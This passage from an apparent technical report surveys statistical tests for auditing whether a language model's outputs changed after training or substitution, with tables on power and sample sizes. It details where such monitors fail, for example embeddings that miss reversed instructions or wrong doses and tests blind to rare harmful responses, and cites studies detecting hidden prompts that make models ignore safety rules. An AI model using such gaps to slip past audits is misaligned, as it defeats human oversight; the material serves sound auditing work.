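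*Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* avoids choosing ε. It projects the points onto many random lines, where optimal transport only requires sorting, and averages the resulting transport costs, so it combines directions rather than regularisation strengths. The test is exact at any sample size under exchangeability. The smallest distance it can detect shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions, and the paper proves that no test can improve on that rate.

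However, the rate applies to the sliced distance, which gets smaller in high dimensions. If every response moves by the same vector in D dimensions, a random line captures, on average, only 1/D of the squared movement, so in a 500-dimensional embedding the squared sliced distance would be 1/500 of the ordinary squared distance. In the paper's experiment with a mean shift in 60 dimensions, the test had less power than MMD, though using more lines helped.

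### Computing cost

The table gives rough operation counts for 1,000 responses from each model, ignoring constant factors. The counts are based on 100 Sinkhorn rounds, 500-dimensional embeddings and, for tests that need shuffles, 999 of them. The MMDAgg count uses the settings in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), which include two batches of 1,999 resamples.

| Test | Settings combined | Approximate operations |
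|---|---|---|
| STEAgg | 5 values of ε | 6 billion |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 2,000 random lines | 6 billion |
| MMDAgg | 5 bandwidths | 80 billion |
| Sinkhorn with shared shuffles | 5 values of ε | 1.5 trillion |
| Density-ratio test | 30 kernel and regularisation pairs | 30 trillion |

The permutation Sinkhorn test takes a lot of computation because each of the 1,000 labellings requires three transport costs at each of five values of ε, but a modern graphics processor should finish in minutes. The auditor calculates the distances between responses once, since shuffling changes only the labels. Adding another ε requires more computation but no new responses from the model.

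STEAgg's running time grows as n³, so samples five times as large take about 125 times as long. Agarwal and Luedtke recommend replacing the largest tables with low-rank approximations, which store a few hundred columns instead of several thousand, but they do not settle how this affects the test's guarantees. In the permutation version, the approximation cannot raise the false-alarm rate if the auditor applies it identically to every labelling, but a crude approximation could reduce power.

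## Turning text responses into points

The tests described so far compare points in space, but a language model produces text. Before running any of them, an auditor has to choose a representation, a rule for turning each response into a list of numbers. The test then compares the distributions of those lists, so the representation determines which changes in behaviour the test can detect.

As with embeddings, a representation fixed in advance cannot raise the false-alarm rate as long as it treats both models' responses alike. Auditors can break this condition by accident. For example, if a developer grades the old model's responses in March and the new model's in June, and the grading model changes in between, the scores may differ even if the responses don't. Auditors can reduce this risk by converting all the responses in one run, in mixed order, with one version of the grading or embedding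 model. An auditor who trains a representation to separate old responses from new ones must train it on data not used in the test, or retrain it for every shuffle.

The test's power, however, depends on the representation. If a safe response and a dangerous one map to the same point, the test can't detect a change from one to the other. More often the two points are close together, and the test needs more responses to detect the change.

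### What sentence embeddings fail to separate

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The software measures cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. One instruction told staff to withhold a study drug from any participant who reported chest tightness. When Frias changed "withhold" to "administer", the new instruction still had a similarity of 0.9608 to the original. The software flagged a rewrite only if the similarity was below 0.60, and it missed all 56 altered meanings that Frias tried.

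When the transport cost is half the squared distance between embeddings scaled to length 1, it equals 1 minus their cosine similarity. Moving a response from "withhold" to "administer" therefore has a transport cost of about 0.039. Frias also tried 15 rewrites that kept the original meaning. Their similarities ranged from 0.869 to 0.993, giving transport costs between 0.007 and 0.131, so a harmless rewording can have three times the transport cost of a dangerous reversal.

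The reason is that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it. In Frias's examples, natural reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original and full restatements about 6%. In an extreme case from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about scholarship funding that differ by two words have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. Under that definition, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are similar because both are about the colour of a horse.

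Wrong doses may be even harder to detect. In Frias's audit, changed quantities and weakened obligations ("must" to "should") were among the worst cases, while negation was closer to chance. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on numerical details and found an average accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. For four-digit numbers, accuracy was at chance. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, similarity between embedded numbers followed their written form more closely than their value. A response that recommends 100 mg might therefore lie closer to one that recommends 1,000 mg than to one that recommends 99 mg.

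Some embeddings preserve part of the difference. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two strongest embedding set-ups placed the reversal further from the original 79–90% of the time, while the set-up in the audited software did no better than chance. These figures are rough because they come from only ten pairs per category, but they suggest that an auditor should test several embedding models on such pairs before choosing one.

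A two-sample test also has an easier task than the software that Frias audited, because it pools hundreds of responses instead of relying on one pair. The small distance between the two sentences matters because wording also varies, which adds noise to the comparison. If a model only ever wrote those two sentences, the small distance would not matter, because the p-value stays the same when every distance shrinks by the same factor and ε is scaled to match.

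### The alternatives to embeddings

An auditor can instead compare two responses token by token and count the positions where they differ, which gives the Hamming distance. The transport test can use this distance without any change to its theory. The auditor represents each position by a list with a 1 for the token that appears there and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Half the squared Euclidean distance between two responses then equals the number of mismatched positions.

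Hamming distance counts a wrong dose as a difference but gives it no more weight than a harmless synonym. It also compares tokens by position, so one extra word at the start of a response shifts every later token, and two nearly identical responses can mismatch almost everywhere. Edit distance would avoid this because it counts an insertion as a single change, but its kernel is not positive for every ε, so the proof that zero divergence means equal distributions would no longer apply.

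Transport and MMD can give different results when token counts stay the same. Suppose a model's answers to a medical question vary in only two tokens. Before training, half the answers are "give 5" and half are "withhold 50". After training, half are "give 50" and half are "withhold 5". Each token is still equally common in its position, so an MMD whose kernel counts matching positions is zero. Every new answer differs from every old one in one position, while the two answers within each set differ in both. With these distances and ε = 1, the Sinkhorn divergence is 1 − 0.566 = 0.434. It falls to zero as ε grows, because in that limit it also compares only how often each token appears in each position.

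A third option is to represent each response by several safety scores, such as whether it refuses, how severe the harm is and how specific the instructions are. These scores can separate a mild response from a severe one with similar wording. A transport test on all the scores together can also find changes in how they combine when each average stays the same, as in the dose example. But the scores omit anything that nobody thought to measure, and noise in the grading carries over to the points.

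The fourth option is to score each response by the probability that a reference model, such as the model before training, assigns to its words. This can detect a wrong dose that an embedding misses. If the reference model gave "50" a probability of 1 in 1,000 at that point, the token's surprisal, or negative natural logarithm of its probability, is 6.9. However, that token adds only 0.028 to the average over a 250-token response. A single score also cannot distinguish between equally probable responses. If half of a model's refusals gave explanations and half offered help, and training made them all offer help, the score might not change.

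| Representation | What it keeps | What it loses or shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence embedding | Topic and much of the wording | Negations, quantities and small changes in long responses |
| Tokens by position | Exact wording, including numbers | Meaning, and similarity between misaligned texts |
| Several safety scores | The chosen kinds of harm | Everything without a score |
| Probability under a reference model | How unusual the wording is | Differences between equally probable responses |

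An auditor can combine these. For instance, the cost between two responses could be

c = (1 − cosine similarity) + ½w²(s − s′)²,

where s and s′ are their severity scores and w sets how much severity counts. With w = ⅓, moving from mild harm (2) to severe harm (5) adds 0.5 to the cost, far more than the 0.039 for Frias's reversal. This is still half a squared distance, so the transport theory applies. The auditor must choose w before comparing the models, and nobody appears to have tested a cost like this on a language model.

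### Scale, dimension, length and style

The scores in each list need a common scale. If one score is severity from 1 to 5 and another is length in tokens, a difference of 100 tokens adds 5,000 to half the squared distance between two responses, while a move from mild to severe harm adds 4.5. The test would depend almost entirely on length. Dividing each score by its standard deviation in the pooled sample avoids this and preserves the permutation test's guarantee, but it makes all the scores count about equally, which may not be what a safety auditor wants.

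Embeddings scaled to length 1 have the opposite problem. The transport cost between two of them is at most 2 and often well below 1, so ε = 1 would smooth so heavily that the divergence would mostly compare mean embeddings.

Reducing an embedding to fewer dimensions can help because tests generally lose power as irrelevant dimensions accumulate. Agarwal and Luedtke kept ten principal components of their image embeddings. With text on many topics, however, the directions of greatest variation may mostly separate topics, which are the same for both models. The reduction could then discard a direction that separates mild responses from severe ones. One remedy is to subtract from each embedding the average for all responses to the same prompt, across both models, before choosing the components. The remaining variation then comes from the models' answers rather than the prompts.

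Response length affects every representation. In a longer response, a single changed word moves the embedding less and makes up a smaller share of the tokens and of the average surprisal. Embeddings also respond strongly to wording. All nine of Frias's embedding set-ups separated texts with high and low word overlap almost perfectly. A model that stopped apologising when it refused could therefore move further in an embedding space than one that started giving dangerous doses.

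### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on token-by-token comparison. They had models continue 25 random 100-character snippets of Wikipedia, each in one of five languages, for 50 tokens at temperature 1. Their statistic was an MMD whose kernel counts the positions where two responses to the same prompt have the same token. Responses to different prompts get a similarity of zero, so the test never compares them. A transport test could do the same by forbidding mass to move between prompts. If both models answer each prompt equally often, the Sinkhorn divergence is then the average of the per-prompt divergences.

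Gao and colleagues compared five reference models, all versions of Llama and Mistral, with copies compressed in three ways and copies with a hidden watermark, and repeated the experiment with ten sets of prompts. With 250 responses per model, or 10 per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, though its power was much lower against fp16. Tests based on exact matches, shared substrings and two classical comparisons of counts all had lower power at that sample size. The Hamming test also kept its power best as responses grew from 1 token to 50.

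This ranking is surprising in theory, because the exact-match kernel can distinguish any two distributions given enough data and the Hamming kernel cannot, as the dose example shows. But there are few exact matches among 250 responses. A representation that discards some information can work better in practice if most of what it discards is noise.

The test was very sensitive to fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a small learning rate on 1,000 examples of either more Wikipedia text or unrelated computer code. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time in both cases, although all its prompts came from Wikipedia. A test this sensitive is likely to report a difference after almost any safety training, whether or not it made the model safer.

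Models from different developers divide text into different tokens, so they have to be compared character by character. This gives each response about 1,000 positions instead of 50, and it lowered the test's power to detect compression and watermarking. The test still easily detected when one model was replaced with another, with 100% power for every pair except some within the Llama family, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, where it was 75%. Comparing a model before and after safety training would rarely have to be done by character, since the tokens usually stay the same.

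Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, spending less than $1 on each, and found that 11 differed from the original weights. Some were further from the original than an entirely different language model would have been.

### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scores responses with a reference model. At each position, the reference model ranks every possible next token from most to least probable. A response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. A response made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero.

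The test has four steps:

1. Get one response to each prompt from the model under audit, and 100 from the reference model.
2. Score all of them.
3. Find where the audited response falls among the 100 reference scores for its prompt, as a fraction between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random.
4. Check whether these fractions are spread evenly across all the prompts, using the Cramér–von Mises test.

If the models are the same, each audited response is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference responses, so the fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the audited model often produces words to which the reference model assigns low probability, the fractions will cluster near 1.

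Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly answers some share of requests with another model. They plotted each test's power against that share, from 0 to 100%, and reported the area under the curve. A test that never did better than its 5% false-alarm rate would have an area of 0.05. The table gives their results for compressed models on ordinary user prompts. The last column is for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores, pooled across prompts.

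| Compressed model | Rank test | Hamming MMD | Pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |

The rank test was best at detecting 4-bit compression, but no method reliably detected the milder 8-bit compression. The rank test was also best at detecting hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, the case closest to a safety audit, with areas of 0.86–0.90 compared with 0.75–0.82 for MMD. It also had the advantage in detecting complete replacement and fine-tuning on either harmless instructions or harmful question-and-answer pairs. It detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the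 data.

Part of this advantage may come from how the tests used their queries. Each test used 100 responses from the audited model, but the rank test took one response to each of 100 prompts, while MMD took 10 responses to each of 10 prompts. The rank test also used 100 reference responses per prompt and the reference model's internal probabilities.

The pooled-score column shows the effect of pooling alone, because that test used the same prompts, responses and scores as the rank test. On the 4-bit Gemma model, its area was 0.017, compared with 0.392 for the rank test. Some prompts lead to more predictable answers than others, and pooling lets those differences hide the effect of the model. The same could happen to a transport test that pools embeddings from many prompts.

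Zhu and colleagues also found a formatting change that distorted the Hamming test's results. One service omitted the space at the start of every response from Mistral, which shifted each character by one position. The Hamming test rejected 100% of the time, and the rank test 19%. After they restored the space, the Hamming test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

### Later comparisons

Other studies have found lower power for model equality testing than its first results suggested. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the test's power against 8-bit compression stayed below 20% on three smaller models. It was higher on two 70B models but dropped to about 5% when only 20% of the responses came from the compressed copy.

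Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers on four kinds of text representation to tell compressed models from the originals. With 10,000 training responses from each version, accuracy ranged from about 49% to 52%, which is no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reported about 98% when using the same kind of classifier to tell entirely different models apart. A two-sample test might still find differences too small for a classifier to use on single responses, but the result suggests that learned text representations can carry very little information about subtle changes.

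*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compared three representations on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. It measured the probability that a changed model gives a larger test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. The Hamming MMD scored 0.670, a separate accuracy for each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and the log-probabilities of a single output token scored 0.915. The accuracies are a list of coarse scores, so their result is encouraging for auditors who would rather use a list of safety scores than raw text. However, they cost more than twice as much as the MMD.

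The choice of prompts can matter as much as the statistic. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model's weights can make it choose one of them every time. With 15 one-token responses per check, this method scored 0.9 on the same measure, compared with 0.61 for the Hamming MMD at similar cost.

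Two recent papers avoid free text almost entirely. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly asked models to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list and compared how often they chose each one. With 250 requests, this comparison clearly separated nearly all of 240 pairings of 16 current models. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recorded which of several equivalent software tools a model chose for a task. The rank test, the Hamming MMD and the paper's own test each rejected equality for all 630 pairs of different models.

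When the provider added its own system prompt to an unchanged model, the Hamming MMD rejected 67% of the time, the rank test 53% and the tool-choice test 7%. Wang and colleagues count these as false positives because they are testing whether the provider has swapped the model. Strictly, a system prompt does change the output distribution, so the text-based tests were often correct to reject. Tool choice is more stable because it doesn't reflect most of what a system prompt changes, and would therefore miss most changes in harmful text too.

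*API-TAIL* (2026) set a stricter standard by requiring each test to tolerate 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the same model, with different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties. Each test had to use the highest threshold that any of these settings needed. Under this standard, with 200 short responses, 10% of them from a substitute model, the rank test and the Hamming MMD both had zero power. The paper's own test had 33% power on one model and 89% on another. It first adjusts for a general shift in how probable the responses are under the reference model, then counts the individual responses that remain extremely improbable. For an auditor worried about a few severe responses, counting extremes may be a better use of log-probabilities than averaging ranks.

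None of these comparisons included a transport test. They also mostly reward sensitivity to any change in a model's weights or settings, whereas a safety audit needs to detect harmful changes in particular. For example, a model's favourite colour is good evidence of which model it is, but no evidence of whether it will help with a phishing email.

### Sinkhorn distances already in use on text

Researchers already compute entropic transport distances between sets of embedded texts. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied what happens when a language model trains repeatedly on its own output. They had a small Qwen model write professional biographies, either by continuing the first words of a real one or by imitating three examples. They embedded the generated and human-written biographies and computed an entropic transport distance between the two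 sets, with squared distance as the cost.

The generated continuations were closest to the human ones at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, and further at 1.2. Biographies that imitated examples were further away than continuations. Proskurina and colleagues used these distances, along with a measure of vocabulary variety, to choose settings for their main experiment. This use is reasonable because it only requires ranking a few options.

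A distance like this would not by itself show that a model had changed. Proskurina and colleagues report an entropically regularised distance, not a Sinkhorn divergence, so two identical sets of varied texts would not score zero. They also give no null distribution or p-value, so a reader who saw a distance of 0.3 could not tell whether an unchanged model would typically produce 0.05 or 0.29.

The missing subtraction can also affect comparisons between distances. When ε is large, the raw cost includes the full variance of each set, so a model that writes less varied text gets a lower cost without being any closer to the target. Proskurina and colleagues found that low-temperature continuations stayed unusually close to the opening words. Low temperature also reduces variety, so if ε was large, some of that closeness could come from this bias. The bias cannot explain all their results, because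 on its own it would also make the lowest temperature, 0.3, the closest match to human text, and the closest matches were at 0.6 and 0.9.

The researchers could turn such a distance into a test with little extra work and without generating new text. They could subtract the self-costs, then repeatedly shuffle the labels on the embedded texts and recalculate the divergence, several hundred times in total.

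*ENIGMA* would be harder to adapt because it compares the internal states of a model in training with those of a reference model, so each set of points comes from a different network. Two networks could produce the same text from different internal states, and a test on those states would reject the null hypothesis even though the output distributions were equal. To compare outputs using internal states, an auditor should run the responses from both versions through one fixed model.

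## Dimension, sample size and rare behaviour

A text embedding usually has hundreds of coordinates, while an auditor may have only a few hundred or a few thousand responses. A permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate under those conditions, but it may have little power. The number of responses needed for good power depends on how many directions the responses really vary in, on the regularisation strength ε, and on the share of responses that has changed.

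### What the entropy term buys

Without the entropy term, transport costs are very hard to estimate in high dimensions. *Lower Complexity Adaptation for Empirical Entropic Optimal Transport* (Groppe and Hundrieser, 2023) summarises the known result for squared distance on a unit cube. In d dimensions, with d greater than four, the worst-case error of an estimate from n samples shrinks as n^(−2/d), and no estimator can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. At this rate, halving the error takes 32 times as many samples in 10 dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as many in 100.

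Genevay and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind for the entropic cost at a fixed ε. Its error is at most a constant times

e^(κ/ε) (1 + ε^(−⌊d/2⌋)) / √n,

where ⌊d/2⌋ is half the dimension, rounded down, and κ depends on the size of the region and the steepness of the cost. The sample size now enters as 1/√n in every dimension, so halving the error always takes four times as many samples. When ε is large, the factor in front of 1/√n settles down to a constant.

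That factor grows rapidly as ε shrinks. For embeddings scaled to length 1, with half the squared distance as the cost, κ is 10. The exponential alone is then about 22,000 at ε = 1 and 10⁴³ at ε = 0.1. A bound that large gives no useful guarantee in a real audit, although the true error may be far smaller.

Genevay and colleagues' simulations were more encouraging. They drew two samples from the same uniform distribution on a cube, calculated the Sinkhorn divergence between them and averaged it over 300 runs. For ε of 1 or more, the divergence fell with sample size at a similar rate in every dimension they tried. For smaller ε, it fell more slowly in higher dimensions.

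For squared distance, later researchers removed the exponential, leaving a factor of 1 + ε^(−⌊d/2⌋). At ε = 0.1, this is still about 100,000 in 10 dimensions. Groppe and Hundrieser also list a bound that does not depend on the dimension, but it includes an exponential factor, e^(C/ε), where C is the largest possible cost. For embeddings of length 1, C is 2, so this factor is about 7 at ε = 1 and about 500 million at ε = 0.1.

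Some deterioration at small ε is unavoidable, because the entropic cost then approaches the unregularised cost, which no method can estimate quickly. In *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport*, Genans and Wintenberger (2026) describe the curse of dimensionality as "not removed but rather shifted into the regularization parameter".

### Counting the dimensions that matter

The intrinsic dimension of a set of embeddings is the dimension of the surface they lie on or near, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, if responses differ only in topic, severity and tone, their 500-coordinate embeddings may lie close to a curved three-dimensional surface.

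Stromme (2023), in *Minimum intrinsic dimension scaling for entropic optimal transport*, proved a bound that depends on the intrinsic dimension instead of the number of coordinates. It uses a covering number, the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover all the points. With the cost rescaled so that it never exceeds 1, the error is at most a constant times

(1 + ε) √(N/n),

where N is the covering number at radius ε/L, and L measures how steeply the cost changes with distance. On a surface of dimension k, N grows roughly as (L/ε)ᵏ. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2ᵏ, which is 8 for a three-dimensional surface and about 10¹⁵ for a fifty-dimensional one.

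The covering number is insensitive to detail smaller than its radius. If small differences in wording scatter the responses slightly around the surface in all 500 directions, the bound barely changes as long as the scatter is well below ε/L. In this sense, ε sets the finest scale at which the test compares responses.

Stromme's N is the smaller of the two models' covering numbers. If one model always gave one of 20 stock refusals, N would be at most 20, however varied the other model's responses were. Groppe and Hundrieser found the same kind of dependence by a different proof. For smooth costs, their factor is ε^(−d/2), where d is the smaller of the two response distributions' dimensions. The Sinkhorn divergence benefits less because it also includes each model's transport cost to itself, and the difficulty of estimating the more varied model's self-cost depends on that model's own covering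 number.

### Why a precise estimate does not guarantee power

These bounds limit how far an estimated transport cost can be from the true one. A test instead has to distinguish a small positive divergence from zero. This is easier in one respect, because the noise that sets the rejection threshold shrinks as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in these bounds.

In another respect, testing can be harder, because the quantity to detect may shrink as dimensions are added. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) made this point about MMD in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. MMD's estimation error does not depend on the dimension, and people had taken this to mean that the MMD test works well in high dimensions.

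Reddi and colleagues argued that the supporting simulations had often made the problem easier as the dimension grew. If two Gaussian distributions differ by 1 in the mean of every coordinate, each added coordinate provides more evidence of the difference. They proposed "fair" alternatives, in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions stays constant as the dimension grows. For these Gaussians, that means shifting the mean of only one coordinate.

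Reddi and colleagues found that, against fair alternatives, the power of the MMD test fell with dimension at every kernel bandwidth they tried. This held for Gaussians with different means, Gaussians with different variances, and Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails. In their approximation for shifted Gaussians, the squared MMD shrinks as 1/d at best. With the median heuristic and a shift of 1, it is about 0.031 in 10 dimensions and 0.0007 in 500. If the bandwidth is too narrow, it shrinks exponentially with dimension. They relied on simulations and approximations, and they say the question is not completely settled. Their evidence on distance-based tests comes from the related problem of testing whether two variables are independent, not from two-sample tests.

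The Sinkhorn divergence does not shrink in this way when the mean shifts, because it includes half the squared shift at any ε and in any dimension, but the noise grows with dimension. Suppose ε is large, one coordinate's mean shifts by 1, and the test must have 80% power at the 5% level. A rough calculation using the weights given earlier for a standard Gaussian shows that the test needs about 33 responses from each model in 10 dimensions and 170 in 500. The table extends the calculation to a change in spread.

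| Change in one coordinate of 500 | Sinkhorn, ε = 500 | Sinkhorn, ε = 20 | Test of that coordinate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from 0 to 1 | 170 | 230 | under 20 |
| Standard deviation from 1 to 2 | 18,000 | 1,000 | under 20 |

The transport cost between two typical points, half their squared distance, is about 500 here, so the median heuristic gives an ε near 500. At that setting the test compares little more than the means. Lowering ε to 20 makes a mean shift slightly harder to detect and a change in spread about 18 times easier. The costs have a standard deviation of about 32, so the better ε for detecting a change in spread is close to the variation in the costs and far below their typical size. An auditor who combines several values of ε should include some well below the median cost.

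### When distances stop carrying information

Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, proved a stronger negative result for permutation tests that use the energy distance, or MMD with a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel, when the number of coordinates p grows much faster than the sample sizes n and m. The tests still work if the two distributions differ enough in their coordinate means or in their total variance. They fail if the sum of the squared differences between the means and the sum of the differences between the variances are both much less than √p/√(nm). If the samples also grow, the power is then no greater than the significance level, so a 5% test detects the change at most 5% of the time. If the samples stay small, the tests lose much of their power, and they lose all of it when the covariances nearly match as well.

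This happens because a squared distance adds up contributions from many coordinates. If the coordinates are only weakly related, the sum is nearly the same for every pair of points, just as the share of heads in 10,000 coin flips is almost always close to half. A smooth kernel is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, and the average of a straight-line function of squared distance depends only on means and total variance, so increases in variance in some coordinates can cancel decreases in others.

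For embeddings scaled to length 1, the total variance equals 1 minus the squared length of the mean embedding, so if the two means match, the total variances match too. An energy-distance or MMD test in this regime would detect a change in the mean embedding and almost nothing else. It could miss a loss of variety around a fixed centre, or a split of moderate responses into milder and worse ones, even if the change affected every response.

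Zhu and Shao also considered the L¹ distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. It compares the whole distribution of each coordinate, not just its mean and variance. But it loses power when each coordinate keeps the same distribution and only the relationships between coordinates change.

The theorem requires the random part of the squared distance to grow only as √p. It would grow as p if a few underlying factors drove most of the coordinates, because those coordinates would vary together. Responses that lie near a low-dimensional surface have this structure.

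Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, proved a positive result for that case. They noted that Reddi and colleagues had not considered data with low-dimensional structure, and they count features extracted by deep neural networks among the data that plausibly have it. Let Δ be the squared difference between the two densities, added up over the surface. For smooth densities on a surface of dimension k, a kernel test similar to MMD has good power once the sample size exceeds a constant times

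(1/Δ)^(2 + k/4).

The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula for the required sample size. Halving Δ multiplies the required sample size by 8 if the intrinsic dimension k is 4, and by 4,096 if k is 40, so a low intrinsic dimension is still essential.

The result still holds when Gaussian noise in every coordinate moves the data off the surface, as long as the noise's standard deviation is below roughly the kernel bandwidth divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. For 500 coordinates, that limit is about 1/22 of the bandwidth. When Cheng and Xie raised the resolution of images in their experiments, which added coordinates but no new kinds of variation, the test kept its power. On handwritten digits, bandwidths much smaller than the median distance worked better than the median heuristic.

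None of these power results covers the Sinkhorn divergence, but they suggest how it might behave, because it also uses only the pairwise distances between responses. If those distances differ by much less than ε, every coupling pairs responses at about the same average distance, and the divergence reduces to a comparison of means. Zhu and Shao's proof does not apply, however, because the Sinkhorn divergence, unlike MMD and the energy distance, is not an average of a fixed function of distance. In Ma and colleagues' five-dimensional simulations, it detected a change in correlation far better than MMD or the energy distance did, but it is unknown whether any of that advantage remains in hundreds of dimensions.

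### The cost of finding a rare behaviour

Suppose training moves a small share δ of responses to a new kind and leaves the others alone. The new output distribution is then

Q = (1 − δ)P + δR,

where R is the distribution of the new responses. *The Riemannian geometry of Sinkhorn divergences* (2024) proves that at a fixed ε, the divergence for a small change of this form is approximately gδ², where g depends on P, R and ε but not on δ. This is because the divergence is flat at its minimum, as Bigot and colleagues showed for distributions on finitely many points.

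Ordinary variation among the other responses produces noise of about 1/n, whatever the value of δ. The test can detect the behaviour only if gδ² exceeds a multiple of 1/n, so the sample needed grows as 1/δ². If the behaviour becomes half as common, the test needs four times as many responses.

Someone who knows which behaviour to look for can count how often it occurs. If it appears in a share δ of responses, the probability of seeing no case in n responses is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/δ. The table compares this sample size with the one the Sinkhorn test needs in the ten-dimensional Gaussian example at large ε. Moving a share δ of the responses a distance D shifts the mean by δD, so the test needs about 33/(δD)² responses from each model. For scale, two ordinary responses in this example are typically about 4.5 apart.

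| Share of new responses | Counter: 95% chance of one case | Sinkhorn test, D = 5 | Sinkhorn test, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 13,000 | 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1.3 million | 330,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 130 million | 33 million |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Sinkhorn test, because one case is not enough to show that the rate has changed. If the old model produces no cases in a sample of the same size, the new one must produce at least five before a one-sided test rejects at the 5% level (½⁵ is about 3%). At a true rate of 1%, an 80% chance of seeing at least five cases requires about 670 responses from each model. That is more than 300, but the required sample size still grows only as 1/δ.

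The counter also loses some of its advantage if the grader makes mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary responses, the auditor has to distinguish a flag rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%, which takes about 1,500 responses from each model. A person who reads the flagged responses can remove most of those errors. More seriously, a counter detects only the behaviour it was built to count.

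### How distance changes the constant

The constant g can vary enormously. A simple case shows how. Let every ordinary response sit at one point and every new response at another, a distance D away. The entries in the self-transport table then have an exact solution, and for very small δ

S_ε ≈ (ε/2) (e^(D²/ε) − 1) δ².

If D² is small compared with ε, the constant is close to D²/2, the ordinary transport cost. If D² is several times ε, the constant is exponentially larger, but the formula holds only while δ is well below e^(−D²/ε). Above that level the divergence grows almost in proportion to δ. The next table gives exact values at ε = 1.

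| Distance D | Divergence at δ = 1% | Divergence at δ = 0.5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000084 | 0.000021 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.00054 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.024 | 2.1 |

Halving the share δ of new responses divides the divergence by four when those responses are close to the old ones, but by little more than two when they are far away. In the second case, with the same background noise, the required sample grows almost as slowly as it would for a test that counts the new responses directly. For any fixed distance and ε, the required sample grows as 1/δ² again once the behaviour is rare enough. At a distance of 3 and ε = 1, that happens well below one response in 8,000.

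Frias's reversed instruction is an unfavourable case because its transport cost from the original is only 0.039. If a model that always gave the original instruction began to give the reversed one 1% of the time, the divergence at ε = 0.1 would be about 0.000006. If it instead gave, equally often, a response whose embedding was perpendicular to the original's, at a transport cost of 1, the divergence would be about 0.007, or 1,200 times as large, even if that response were harmless nonsense.

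In practice the ordinary responses also vary, and that variation would hide the small divergence long before it hid the large one. Lowering ε can raise the constant for a distant cluster, but it also adds noise.

### When the test is likely to have useful power

The test is most likely to work when the responses vary in few effective dimensions, the change is large as measured by the chosen distance, and ε is small enough to register the change but not so small that it magnifies every difference in wording. An auditor can check each of these conditions before comparing the two models.

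Genans and Wintenberger estimate intrinsic dimension with a method that takes little computation. It starts with n responses and averages the squared distance from each of many further responses to its nearest neighbour among them. This average falls as n^(−2/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. If using four times as many responses halves the average, the intrinsic dimension is about 4. If the average falls by only 5%, the dimension is about 54. The estimate can depend on scale, because data may look two-dimensional at large distances and eight-dimensional at small ones, so the auditor should use distances comparable to the change of interest. Genans and Wintenberger tested the method on artificial surfaces and images, but not on text.

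The auditor can check the distance and ε together by planting a known change. They could collect two sets of responses from the old model, replace 5% of one set with severely harmful responses written for the purpose, and run the test. Repeating this with fresh samples and different percentages of harmful responses would show what the test can detect with the responses, embedding and values of ε that the audit will use.

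The transport test will probably do better in such trials when a change affects a sizeable share of responses. In the ten-dimensional example with D = 5, detecting a change in 10% of responses takes about 130 responses from each model, compared with 13,000 for a change in 1%. A developer who can describe a dangerous behaviour that appears once in a thousand responses should count it directly.

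## Prompts, repeated sampling and false alarms

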